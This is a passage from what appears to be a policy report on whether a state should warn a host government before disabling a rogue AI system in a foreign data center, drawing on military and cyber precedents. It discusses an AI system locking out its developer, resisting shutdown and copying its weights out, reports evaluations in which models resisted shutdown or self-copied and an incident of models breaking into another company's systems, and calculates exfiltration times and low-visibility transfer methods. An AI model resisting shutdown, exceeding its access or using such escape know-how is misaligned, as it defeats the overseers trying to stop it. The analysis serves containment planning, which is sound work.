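The acting state may be wrong. Its analysts traced the attacks on the hospitals to one data center, but the AI system might be running elsewhere and only passing its traffic through a server rented at that data center. Or the attacks might come from criminals who are using the system, and arresting them would do more good than switching the system off. If the acting state disables the wrong machines, it harms innocent customers and the attacks continue.

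The operator may be able to explain the activity in a sentence. CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts that in the July 2026 incident, OpenAI could eventually explain that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems to complete a test. An outside government that saw only the stolen credentials would have had good reason to suspect a hostile state. But OpenAI didn't know at first, so an operator may truthfully say it knows nothing and still be the source of the problem.

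An operator also has reasons to call a true alarm false. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting a fictional AI model that the government had funded. The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model, so they relied on what the developer chose to share, which might be biased. The host in the example could likewise end up passing on the developer's reassurances without being able to check them. A correction is most useful when the acting state can verify it, for instance by seeing whether the attacks stop when the host blocks one server.

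Information about who else uses the building is easier to trust, and the host can often supply it within hours. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which discusses how rival states might sabotage each other's AI projects, argues that coordination and transparency reduce the risk of disabling data centers that only run consumer services. The same is true of data centers that hospitals rely on. If the acting state learns that a hospital keeps its patient records on the same servers, it can ask for an hour's delay, or for the technicians to shut down only certain racks.

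The value of correction depends mostly on what the acting state already knows. If it has been inside the management software for weeks, it may know better than the host which jobs run on which servers, but it still won't know which jobs people's lives depend on.

### Iran's notice before two missile strikes

The best-known cases in which a warning may have limited escalation are military, and the analogy is loose. In January 2020 a US drone strike in Baghdad killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Iran retaliated on January 8 by firing missiles at Ain al-Asad and another base in Iraq that housed American troops. Al Arabiya's *Iran sent warning to Iraqi PM before attack on military base* (2020) reports a statement from the Iraqi prime minister's office about the warning. According to the statement, Iran told him verbally after midnight that an attack was imminent and would be limited to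 places where US forces were, but did not name them. CSIS's *When Iran Attacks* puts the launch at about 1:30 a.m., so Iraq had at most an hour and a half's notice.

The base had been preparing for much longer. According to RNZ's *Hours of forewarning saved US, Iraqi lives from Iran's missile attack* (2020), two Iraqi officers stationed there told Reuters that soldiers had started moving people and weapons into bunkers nearly eight hours before the attack, and one source said that no aircraft remained in the open by midnight. It isn't clear how they knew. An adviser told Reuters that Iran had sent warnings through one Arab and one European country, but Reuters could not verify this, according to The Fiji Times. Iran's former foreign minister Mohammad Javad Zarif believed that the Iraqi prime minister had told the Americans that evening, according to Iran International. The strike killed no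 Americans, and an early count cited in TASS's *Tehran says Baghdad was notified ahead of Iranian missile strike* (2020) put the injured at 11. The United States did not strike back.

On June 23, 2025, after American strikes on its nuclear facilities, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest US base in the Middle East. A Qatari officer counted 19 missiles, one of which hit the base without causing casualties, according to AP's *Qatar says one of 19 missiles fired by Iran impacted the base* (2025). President Trump thanked Iran for "early notice".

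Accounts differ on whether Iran also warned Qatar, the host. *Iran informed Qatar in advance of strikes on US bases* (Oman Observer, 2025) carried a Reuters story in which a source said that Iran had coordinated the strikes with Qatar. Qatar's foreign ministry spokesman, Majed Al Ansari, denied any coordination but told The National (2025) that a first warning had come that morning, hours before the launch at around 7:30 p.m. According to the CNN report in Egypt Independent, however, Qatar got its information from Washington and nothing directly from Iran. ABC 17 News reported that, according to another Qatari official, the target became clear only about an hour before the attack because the earlier missile movements could have been a feint.

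The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025) calls Iran's strike in Qatar largely symbolic. Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran five hours after the strike. Qatar's prime minister promised a diplomatic and legal response instead of a military one, according to Prothom Alo's *How Iran's 'telegraphed' strikes on Qatari soil paved way to Israel truce*. But Qatar summoned Iran's ambassador the next day, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Summons Iranian Ambassador* (2025) condemns a "blatant violation" of Qatar's sovereignty and reserves the right to respond. Any remaining goodwill did not prevent Iran from attacking Qatar again, on a much larger scale, in 2026.

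Both episodes ended without further escalation, but how much the notice contributed is unclear. Iran seems to have wanted a visible retaliation that did little damage, and a warning served that aim by giving the other side time to take cover or shoot the missiles down. The acting state in the example, by contrast, needs its operation to succeed. At Ain al-Asad, the soldiers had hours to move people and aircraft out of the way, and an acting state would fear an AI system doing something similar with the same lead time.

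The strikes are also weak evidence about mistaken identity, since everyone knew who had fired the missiles. They are better evidence that a host wants to know an operation's aim and extent. Iraq learned even from Iran's vague message that its own forces were not the target. In the example, the acting state might similarly tell the host that it will leave the tax office's servers alone.

### When a warning sounds like an ultimatum

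A warning can also start a quarrel. A government that hears "we will switch off servers in your capital on Thursday" may take it as an ultimatum and guard the building, because giving way would look weak. The legal demand that comes before a countermeasure adds to this problem, because the host will understand that something may follow if it refuses. States also deliberately use warnings as threats. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a nuclear crisis game in which one team gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate with nuclear weapons and planned to tell its adversary.

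The usual reply is that the host's reaction depends on what the message says and how it is delivered. If the ambassador brings evidence, identifies the system and asks for technicians, the host has an alternative to resisting. A private meeting also lets its leaders cooperate without appearing to give in. In European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran, officials found specific, practical information for the most exposed organizations more useful than broad warnings or silence. This finding offers only modest support for the reply, because a hospital that receives security advice is in a different position from a government that learns of a foreign operation on its soil.

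The reply is partly right. Harding and colleagues report that players in the CSIS games did not ask what the attacker had intended, and most said intent didn't matter when the organizers raised it. One player in the China game argued that anyone who puts lye in drinking water knows people will die. If the shutdown kills patients, the host may likewise give no weight to the acting state's good intentions.

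Tactful wording also can't disguise a decision the acting state has already made. If it will go ahead on Thursday whatever the host does, the message is an ultimatum. To avoid this, the ambassador can ask the host on Tuesday to shut the system down, and the acting state can cancel its operation if the host does. Not mentioning Thursday makes the request less threatening, but the host may feel deceived if it later learns that the date was already set.

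### When silence is most costly

Silence is especially risky if the host has nuclear weapons, though perhaps not because fear of being hacked would lead the host to fire first. In the game that Schneider and colleagues ran, 580 players formed 115 teams, each leading a nuclear-armed state in a territorial crisis with another. Some teams learned that their adversary could hack their nuclear command system, some that they could hack the adversary's, some both and some neither. Fear of being hacked did not lead teams to fire first. In the more violent of two scenarios, only teams that could hack the other side used nuclear weapons. The rate was 21 percent among those that were not vulnerable themselves and 11 percent among those that were.

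But many vulnerable teams responded by delegating launch authority to lower commanders or automating it, which makes an accidental launch more likely. Switching off an AI system in a commercial data center is a much smaller provocation than hacking nuclear command, but a host that finds an unexplained intruder in one building may wonder what else the intruder has reached. A physical strike would leave even less time to think, since radar crews would have to guess where the missile was heading, as Russian crews did with a Norwegian research rocket in 1995.

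An existing crisis makes a wrong guess more likely. In the CSIS game about China, intelligence agencies had low confidence that China had poisoned Chicago's water, but China was also moving against Taiwan, and this seemed to reduce the players' doubts. The transcript contains the word "Taiwan" 50 times and "Chicago" 11 times. If the host is already in a standoff with the acting state or one of its allies, it will probably see an outage as part of that conflict. The acting state therefore has more reason to explain itself, though the host will also be less inclined to believe a warning or to help.

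The third sign is a data center that also serves the military or essential services. In a 2017 war game, attacks on civilian nuclear power and on sectors with strong links across the economy were the most likely to become national security incidents, according to the Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017). *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that data centers that train and run military AI will become plausible targets as rival armed forces adopt it, so officers who find an intruder in one may assume that an enemy attack has begun. Governments have not made their red lines on AI infrastructure clear, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that they will depend on how much a state's military relies on the AI in question. The acting state can check the data center's advertised customers for hospitals and ministries,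 but a military customer may well not be listed.

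## Estimating what a warning would give away

A warning can defeat the operation only if it reaches a party that would try to save the AI system and has enough time to do it. The host, the operator and the AI system itself might each try, for different reasons. A government usually needs hours or days to act on a message, and a company may need weeks to move its business, but an AI system with a fast connection might need only minutes. A lead time that is safe if the warning reaches one of them can therefore be far too long if it reaches another.

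### What the host could do with a warning

The host may want the AI system for itself. A model that can break into hospital and bank networks abroad would interest most security services, and the ambassador's evidence would show the host how capable it is. By Tuesday afternoon the host could have soldiers at the data center and technicians disconnecting the servers. That would end the attacks but leave the host with the model. The warning would therefore have succeeded if the acting state only wanted to protect its hospitals, but not if it also wanted to keep the model out of every government's hands, in which case silence would have been better. The acting state should decide which of these it wants before it estimates anything else.

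A host with no interest in the model might still obstruct the operation because it objects to foreigners acting on its territory. If the warning reveals the method, the host's technicians will look for the hidden access to the management software and close it, as any competent security team would.

Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 is a well-documented, though military, example of a state preparing valuable sites for an attack. Israel began bombing on June 13, and that day Iran's foreign minister wrote to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN nuclear watchdog, that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Rafael Grossi says he replied that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material. US bombers struck on the night of June 21. By then, commercial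 satellites had photographed unusual traffic at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. TWZ's *Iran’s Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes* (2025) quotes the satellite company Maxar, which saw 16 trucks on the access road on June 19. A day later, most of them had moved about a kilometer away, and bulldozers were working near the entrance.

TWZ argues that the vehicles at Fordow were probably there mostly to seal the site against a ground raid, though many people assumed that Iran was using them to drive its uranium away. They were largely dump trucks, and images from after the strike show the tunnel entrances packed with dirt. Two outside experts, Jeffrey Lewis and David Albright, read the images of Fordow and of another site, Isfahan, in a similar way, according to OPB's *Satellites show damage to Iran's nuclear program* (2025). But Lewis also pointed out that if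 Iran could run trucks in broad daylight, it could have moved uranium as well.

Some material may have moved even earlier. On June 9, four days before the first bombs, a truck carrying 18 blue containers entered a tunnel at Isfahan (Arab News, *Iran's highly enriched uranium most likely still at Isfahan site*, 2026). The containers probably held highly enriched uranium, though some analysts also considered whether the move was a deliberate deception (Balluffier, *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025*, 2026).

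Inspectors still can't say where Iran's highly enriched uranium is. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent when the bombing began, enough for ten weapons if enriched further (Murphy, 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). In March 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that almost half of it had been in the Isfahan tunnels and was probably still there (Crellin, 2026). In April he said most of the stock was at Isfahan, but called this a "best estimate" because his inspectors had not been able to check. In September four Western powers complained in a joint statement that the agency had "lost all visibility" over the stock (UK Government, 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*). As of November 19 it was still unaccounted for, and Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the strikes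 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

This evidence doesn't show how a host state would react to a quiet diplomatic notice. Iran was reacting to a war that had already begun, except in the case of the June 9 truck, which came before the war. If Grossi's estimate is right, most of the uranium was at Isfahan when the war began and has stayed there, so the traffic at Fordow is better evidence of a state shielding something than moving it.

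But shielding can be enough to spoil an operation. Iran made a ground raid much harder by burying the entrances, and TWZ asks whether this contributed to the American decision to bomb. In the AI example, if the host closed the hidden access, the acting state would have to give up or use something cruder, such as cutting the network or launching a strike. The search for the uranium is also a discouraging precedent. After 17 months, with satellite images and a UN agency investigating, nobody outside Iran can say for certain whether several hundred kilograms of uranium moved. Copying model weights would be even harder to detect, because satellite images would not show it.

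### What the operator could do with a warning

The developer in the example wants its system stopped, so it has no reason to help the system escape. It may still want to keep the weights, which probably cost a lot to produce. But most developers keep backups, and if this one already has a copy in another country, a warning wouldn't help it save them.

If the data-center company hears that its building may be shut down on Thursday, it will probably start moving the hospitals, shops and ministries it serves to other sites, as a responsible company should. The risk is that its software also moves the AI system, which could happen even if everyone at the company is loyal.

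An operator that profits from the harm would use a warning differently. US courts have accepted this reasoning in cases about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Under Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may issue a temporary order without notifying the other side only if sworn facts clearly show that irreparable harm would occur before that side could be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also explain in writing why the judge should not require notice.

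In February 2010 a federal court in Virginia granted Microsoft such an order against the unidentified operators of the Waledac botnet. The order cut off 277 internet domains connected with the botnet. Microsoft argued that the operators, if warned, would move their control system elsewhere and destroy evidence. In 2011 it won a similar order against the Rustock botnet. US marshals and Microsoft staff went together to seize servers from hosting companies in several cities, so that the operators could not switch to other machines first. Microsoft used the same kind of order against the TrickBot botnet in 2020.

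The orders show that judges found the danger of relocation credible, but not that relocation would have happened. The judges heard only Microsoft's side, and because nobody warned the operators, nobody learned how fast they would have moved. Botnet operators also expect raids and build their networks to survive them, unlike ordinary cloud companies. Still, the reasoning in the orders is close to that behind the exception for urgent countermeasures.

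#### How long customers took to leave the Gulf data centers

An honest operator may find it hard to move running workloads quickly even when it badly wants to. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 gave many companies a strong reason to relocate theirs. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that the drones damaged two sites in the Emirates and a third in Bahrain. Fortune reported that banking and payment services were among those that failed.

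Cloud companies normally protect customers from a failure by keeping spare capacity at other sites nearby. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that this didn't work here because the attacks damaged several sites at once. ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026) reports that within days Amazon was advising customers to restore their work in the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region, depending on their operational and regulatory requirements.

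Many customers had not finished moving three weeks later. On March 24, after more drone activity disrupted the Bahrain service, Amazon said it was still helping customers move to servers elsewhere, as Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reports. CRN's *AWS Data Center ‘Disrupted’ By Drones In Middle East* quotes Amazon's advice to "continue to migrate to other locations". Later, during a truce, the company expected repairs to take months and again strongly recommended that customers leave, according to Tom's Hardware.

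These reports don't give the time any one customer took to move, and they probably make relocation look slower than it can be. Reporters had no reason to cover a company that switched to Frankfurt on the first morning. Some workloads in the Emirates kept running normally, so their owners could wait. Other customers had to recover data from damaged buildings, which a customer with a day's warning and working servers would not have to do. Rules about where a bank may keep its records also slowed some moves, but an AI system that has already broken into foreign networks won't follow them.

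Still, the delays give some indication of what makes a workload hard to move. A bank has to move its databases without losing a transaction, reconnect them to other banks' systems and test the result before customers can use it. An operator training an AI model on thousands of chips has to find a second cluster of similar size that is idle. A few hours' notice probably gives away little in either case. The same notice is riskier for the acting state when a small job already has a standby copy at another site, because the operator might switch to that copy in minutes.

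### What the AI system could do with a warning

A warning to the host state may also reach the AI system. The system has already changed the developer's credentials, so it may also be reading the developer's email. If the host calls the data-center company and an engineer there emails the developer to ask what is going on, the system could learn of the plan within the hour. In evaluations from 2025 and 2026, some models resisted shutdown or copied themselves to other machines, though not all models did so, or did so reliably.

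How quickly a system could copy itself depends partly on the transfer time, which is the file size divided by the connection speed. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte, if each parameter is stored in 8 bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds.

| Outbound speed | 1 terabyte (8 bits per parameter) | 0.5 terabytes (4 bits per parameter) |
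|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |

The last column is there because developers often compress models to 4 bits per parameter, with some loss of quality. A system with little time might accept that loss.

With the two days' notice in the example, link speed hardly matters. A system that learned of the plan on Tuesday morning and copied steadily until Thursday morning would need only about 46 megabits per second, which a good home connection can provide. A short lead time may protect the operation if the link is slow, but a lead time of days will not.

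#### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes the system can use the whole connection, which it usually can't. It shares the link with the data center's other customers, and the company may cap how much each account sends out. In the example, the AI system occupies a tenth of the building, and a tenth of a 100-gigabit link would bring the copying time back to 13 minutes. A company that has prepared for theft of model weights might set a far lower cap on the machines that store them. Barnett and colleagues think securing weights this way still needs significant effort before it works in practice, so the acting state shouldn't assume such a cap exists.

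Someone may also notice the transfer and stop it. This is more likely if the system copies the weights quickly, because a single job that suddenly fills the link looks odd on any monitoring screen. A slow copy is harder to spot. A 100-gigabit link running half full carries about 540 terabytes a day, so the weights would add less than a fifth of a percent to a day's traffic. To catch that, the company would need to watch which machine is sending and where the data is going, and the system may control the logs.

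A copy also needs hardware to run on. One terabyte of weights won't fit in the memory of an ordinary computer's graphics chip, but a standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory, just enough for the weights and a little working space. The system might therefore need to rent or break into only one or two such servers to run a single copy, though it would need many more to continue everything it was doing before. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks by cloud providers to stop rogue systems from getting hardware this way. They also describe models that run only on particular chips, but rate that technology as lacking working prototypes.

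A copy that only waits needs little hardware, and renting a terabyte of storage costs a few tens of dollars a month. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves a small program running to follow the news. When reports suggest that governments are relaxing their containment measures, the program reassembles the system. He expects this to run slowly and need a great deal of computation. The scenario is speculation, and no one has observed it, but it means the acting state could watch every large data center in the world and still miss a new copy.

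Comparing the calculation with the Gulf evidence shows why a single estimate of "time to relocate" would mislead. The bank must keep its service running while it moves everything the service depends on. The AI system only has to get a file out, and it can let its current work stop. Even to resume its attacks, it would need little beyond the weights, some software to run them and its stolen passwords, which are small compared with what the bank must move. The acting state could therefore regret giving the AI system even an hour's warning, in a case where it could reasonably give an operator a day's notice of an outage.

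### Why a warning costs most in the middle range

What matters is how much a warning changes the outcome. A simple way to write this is:

cost of the warning = (chance that a copy survives with the warning − chance that one survives without it) × harm that the surviving copy would do

Some invented figures show how the difference behaves.

| Situation | Chance without a warning | Chance with a warning | Difference |
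|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed off, no other copies | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Connected, no other copies known | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Many copies already running elsewhere | 97% | 98% | 1 point |

A warning adds little risk if the system is sealed off and can't do much with the news, or if it has already spread and will survive the loss of the building anyway. A warning is riskiest when there is probably only one copy and the system has a way to make another. Gruetzemacher's short window, in which a capable system has escaped but has no backup, is such a case. A weak system may not be in this position even if it has an internet connection. What Gruetzemacher calls a nuisance rogue, for example, resists shutdown and could do real harm but lacks the ability or access to be hard to contain. The acting state could probably warn the host about a system like that without much worry.

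Both safe ends of the range are less safe than the figures imply. In July 2026, OpenAI thought its models were in an isolated environment until they turned up in Hugging Face's systems, so a system should count as "sealed off" only if someone has physically checked its connections. Isolation also doesn't stop the host from seizing the machines. At the other end, the copies the acting state knows about may be decoys or minor helpers, while the targeted building holds the only complete set of weights. In that case the system belongs in the middle range, and a careless warning could still do a lot of damage.

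The true difference may well be much smaller than 40 points. The system in the example already knows that people want to stop it, since the developer has sent the command and the system has locked the developer out. If it wanted a copy elsewhere and could make one, it would probably have done so already, perhaps days ago, and the acting state's secrecy would no longer matter. If it hasn't made a copy, perhaps something prevents it, such as a cap on outbound traffic or the lack of a server to run on, and a warning to the host wouldn't remove either obstacle.

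The objection is strong, but it leaves out the effect of a deadline. A system that expects to keep running has a reason to avoid a large transfer that somebody might notice. Once it knows that the servers will go down on Thursday, staying quiet no longer protects it, and making a copy becomes worth the risk of being noticed. The warning would then matter because it revealed the date and place of the shutdown, not the existence of enemies. That seems plausible for a system that plans ahead, though no experiment has tested it under similar conditions.

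The middle range is also where the host's help is worth most, so the acting state can't decide simply by noting that a warning would give a lot away. It has to find out whether it is in the middle range.

### What to find out before deciding

The acting state should first establish where the known copies of the system are, whether they are running and who controls them. The system could use a copy on a cloud account it can log in to, but not a backup on a disconnected disk in the developer's safe. The developer could probably answer these questions in a few minutes, but asking would reveal the acting state's interest, so the state may instead have to look for other servers that behave like the ones attacking its hospitals. Finding none would make it less likely that other copies exist, but would not rule out a dormant one.

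The acting state can check the outbound bandwidth more easily, since its hidden access to the management software should show the speed of the link, any caps on the AI system's share and the traffic over the past few days. The speed also determines whether the state could warn the host and still stop the weights from being copied out. If its own staff watch the link and can switch the servers off ten minutes after a surge begins, only 7.5 percent of a one-terabyte file would have left at 1 gigabit per second, which is unlikely to be useful to anyone. At 100 gigabits per second, the whole file would have left in about 80 seconds. Watching for a surge catches only a rushed transfer, so the staff should also look for slow, steady traffic from the machines that hold the weights.

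Spare hardware elsewhere is harder to measure, because many companies rent out servers with suitable chips. But the acting state can narrow the search to accounts that the developer already holds and any that the system has opened or stolen. If the providers are subject to its law, it can have them freeze those accounts before anyone speaks to the host. That would not stop the system from storing a copy, but it would make running one harder. A sudden freeze might alert the system, so the acting state should time it carefully.

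Finally, the acting state needs to know who reads the operator's messages. The management software may show whether the AI system has logged in to the developer's email, chat or telephone system. Even if it shows no logins, the state should assume that the AI system can read anything the developer writes on a network the system has already entered. The data-center company's email may be safer, though probably not if the two companies have been writing to each other about the fault since Monday. If the host's ministry deals with the data center through a shared mailbox that thirty employees can open, the acting state should also count all thirty as recipients of its warning.

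## Limiting a warning: who is told, and what

The acting state can give partial notice by limiting who receives the warning, what it reveals, or both. If thirty people can open the host ministry's mailbox, for example, the state can warn someone else or leave out the address of the data center. It should make these two choices separately, because a full account given to one careful person may be safer than a vague one sent to a whole ministry.

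### Who receives the warning

A warning prevents a misreading only if it reaches the people who would decide how the host responds. The head of government is best placed to prevent one, because they can tell the armed forces to hold back and can consent on the state's behalf. But heads of government don't know technical details such as which cables enter a data center, and once they ask somebody, the acting state loses control over how many people know.

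An intelligence or military counterpart is used to keeping secrets and may already have a secure line to the acting state. That lowers the risk of a leak to the operator, but the counterpart may keep the secret from the host's ministers, who would then misread the outage. Security services are also the part of the host government most likely to want the model for themselves.

Many countries have a national cyber emergency team that helps companies and ministries respond to attacks. Its engineers would understand the evidence quickly and probably know someone at the data center. But passing warnings on is their job, so the news may spread, and they have little say over retaliation. A regulator has even less say over it, and its lawyers would normally write to a company before ordering it to do anything. Regulators can act quickly if a law already provides for it. EU rules give hosting companies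 one hour to remove terrorist content after an order, according to The Record's *European police tackle Islamic State and al-Qaida propaganda and recruitment websites* (2024), though taking down a web page is much easier than disconnecting a building.

The operator can act without waiting for any ministry, but warning it does not reassure the host government. In the example, the AI system may be reading the developer's email, so the data-center company is safer to warn than the developer, especially if the acting state sends a person instead of a message.

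A trusted third state is useful if the host would not believe the acting state. It can check the evidence and vouch for it, but involving another government adds the risk that it might leak the plan. A third state can also help even if the host gets no warning. The acting state could leave a dated account of its plan with the third state, which could confirm after the shutdown that the aim was to stop one AI system. The host would then be less likely to misread the operation, but the acting state would not have had the host's help beforehand.

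### What the warning reveals

| What the host learns | Effect on misreading | What a leak would give away |
|---|---|---|
| That something will happen | Small, and it may cause alarm | Little, since the AI system already knows that people want to stop it |
| Why | Large, because the host learns that it is not the target | The evidence, and perhaps how the acting state got it |
| Which site | Moderate, because the host can recognize the outage | Which system to move or copy |
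| When | Moderate, because ministers can expect the outage | The deadline for moving or copying it |
| By what means | Usually small | The hidden access, which the host could then close |

Explaining the reason for the operation reassures the host most and gives the AI system very little it can use. The ambassador can say that an AI system is attacking hospitals, and that the acting state has no quarrel with the host, without giving the target's address. The method is usually the worst thing to disclose. A physical strike is an exception, because the host needs to know what its radar crews are about to see and which building to empty.

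But an acting state that wants the host's help still has to name the site and accept the risk.

### Operation Glowing Symphony

In the closest known precedent for the example, the US government argued for weeks in 2016 about whom to tell about Operation Glowing Symphony, a planned attack by US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, on the online propaganda of the Islamic State (ISIS). Much of the public information about the argument comes from Nakashima (2017), *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate*, a Washington Post article based on interviews with current and former officials. The Pentagon listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria that might have been hosting ISIS material. The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies* goes further than the original report by stating that the hosting sites were in 35 countries.

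The plan was to log in to the group's administrator accounts with stolen passwords, delete videos and other files, and change the passwords to lock the owners out. Operators also caused faults that would look like ordinary IT problems, according to *Operation Glowing Symphony (2016)*, an entry in the toolkit of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited center.

#### The argument over telling the hosts

The CIA, the State Department and the FBI objected when they learned that the military meant to act inside other countries without notifying those countries. CIA Director John Brennan, Secretary of State John Kerry, FBI Director James Comey and Director of National Intelligence James Clapper argued that notice was necessary, especially to allies, because they feared losing those countries' cooperation on law enforcement, intelligence and counterterrorism. One former official asked how Americans would react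 if an ally acted against servers in the United States without notice.

Defense Secretary Ashton Carter, Cyber Command's Admiral Michael Rogers and General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed giving notice. They argued that the military's existing authority did not require it and that the operation would cause no collateral harm. They also warned that news of the operation could leak, which might tip off ISIS and let other adversaries discover Cyber Command's methods.

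Germany was a major point of contention. It was a close ally but had quarreled with Washington a few years earlier over reports that the US had intercepted Chancellor Angela Merkel's calls. Notice was not the only issue. *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020) cites a former official who said some of the dispute was over "collect vs destroy", meaning whether to watch the group's accounts or wipe them.

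The agencies that depended on foreign partners wanted to give notice, and the people responsible for the operation's success did not. An acting state should expect the same split in its own government and be wary if only one of these groups takes part in the decision.

The launch slipped from the end of September to November. Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, lists an agreed notification plan dated November 4, four days before the military authorized the operation. The released copy is almost all blacked out except for points of contact for Israel and the Netherlands, so outsiders can't tell what the United States told each country, which official it told, or how far in advance.

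#### What happened afterwards

Nakashima reports that Washington notified about 15 countries but Cyber Command acted in only five or six. So at least nine or so governments heard about an operation that never took place on their territory. Perhaps the planners didn't yet know where they would act. But each unneeded notice created some risk of a leak without preventing any misreading, which is a reason to locate the target before telling anyone.

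The public record doesn't show that any of the 15 governments leaked the warning. Intercepted messages suggested that some ISIS members had no idea what was happening to their platforms. In a 2019 broadcast carried by NPR Illinois, one operator recalled knowing within about 15 minutes that the operation was on course. This is mild evidence that a government can warn several others and still surprise its target.

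A heavily redacted passage in U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* refers to "the degree to which the adversary exploited this opportunity". The legible text does not identify the adversary or the opportunity. Vavra (2020), in *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains*, takes the passage to mean that ISIS may have come close to discovering the operation. Marks, in *Here’s the inside story of Cyber Command's campaign to hack ISIS*, suggests that another state, such as Russia or Iran, may have been watching from inside the same networks. Neither Vavra nor Marks links the passage to the notices sent to host countries.

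Arguing late also caused a problem, according to the same assessment, U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*. Resolving other agencies' formal objections took so long that the command could not carry out some part of the operation as originally designed. The description of that part is blacked out. The command nevertheless judged that the timing had achieved the desired effect. It also called notification strategies, closely coordinated between the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, "paramount to operational success" where they are required. It judged the communication plan adequate during planning but said it "waned during execution". The parts that are not blacked out seem to concern American agencies more than foreign governments, but a host state that hears nothing after the first warning could have the same complaint.

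Cyber Command deleted ISIS material from several servers, including one in Germany. Washington gave Berlin some kind of notice but did not seek its agreement beforehand, which caused much frustration, according to *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies* (Smeets, 2019). Smeets worries that such operations erode trust in ways that are hard to see from outside. Adversaries could also exploit the friction by routing their attacks through allies that object to American operations on their networks.

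Police cooperation, at least, seems to have survived. Eurojust's *Major takedown of critical online infrastructure* describes a June 2024 operation that took down Islamic State-linked servers in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Iceland. That operation came more than seven years later, so cooperation may have weakened in between.

About a month into the campaign, American intelligence officers concluded that ISIS had restored the deleted material or moved it to new servers. The military still called the operation a success, because it counted temporary disruption as an achievement. ISIS could have recovered without a leak, since a group with backups can restore what it lost once an attack is over.

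The host's help doesn't solve this problem either. SecurityWeek's *EU, US Police Cripple Islamic State Media Mouthpieces* describes an April 2018 operation across eight countries in which police seized ISIS media servers. The website of the group's Amaq news agency was back online on May 1, according to ICCT, a counterterrorism research center in The Hague. An AI system with a working copy elsewhere could also return, even if the acting state had handled its warning carefully.

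Most of the differences between Glowing Symphony and the example make the example harder. The hosts in dispute were allies, and a few leaked videos would have done far less harm than an escaped AI system. ISIS also had no known way to intercept the German government's communications.

### Three limited warnings in the example

The acting state plans to switch off the servers on Thursday. It could limit its warning in at least three ways.

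#### A general warning that names no site

An ambassador could tell the head of government that a dangerous AI system is running somewhere in the country and that foreign action may follow that week. The warning would leave out the system's address so that nobody could pass it on.

A warning that omits the data center's address may still reach the AI system. The host government will want to know which data center is involved, and its cyber emergency team may write to every operator in the country. One of those messages would arrive in the developer's inbox, where the system might read it.

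A warning that contains only what the ambassador said above would alarm the host but be too vague to be useful. The host can't help or correct a mistake, and it may put its forces on alert for two days.

The ambassador could give a more useful warning without naming the site. The message could include the reason, a promise to leave military and government systems alone, and a telephone number staffed day and night. The promise would have to be true, which is a problem if the outage might also take down government servers, such as the tax office's. When the outage begins, the host could compare the explanation with what it sees, and would be more likely to believe the acting state's next call. Iran didn't name any sites in its message to Iraq in January 2020 either, but it told Baghdad that it was aiming only at American forces.

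Sending the message an hour ahead instead of two days would also leave less time for a search. A general warning is therefore a reasonable way to prepare the host for a later explanation, but a poor way to get help. If the host is already in a military crisis, even this improved warning may do more harm than good.

#### A full warning to one official

The acting state could instead tell one official everything, choosing someone who can order a network cut, such as the head of the host's cyber agency. It would hand over the address, the evidence and the planned hour in person, and ask the official not to mention any of it by email.

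This official could help at once, or point out that the building also supports an ambulance service. The weakness is that the official will usually have to tell other people. He or she may need a lawyer to confirm the power to give the order, an engineer to find the right cables and a minister to approve it. Suppose that each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of leaking the warning in time to matter, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 percent with five people and 45 percent with thirty. The 2 percent figure is invented, and people in one office don't leak independently, but the risk grows with each person told. The acting state should therefore ask whom the official would have to tell before it gives any specifics.

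Relying on one official creates other problems. The official may be unreachable, or may decide that the host should keep the model. If the official tells no one else, the rest of the government will be as surprised as if there had been no warning, so the acting state would still need to call the head of government when the servers go down.

#### A request to isolate the site, with reasons to follow

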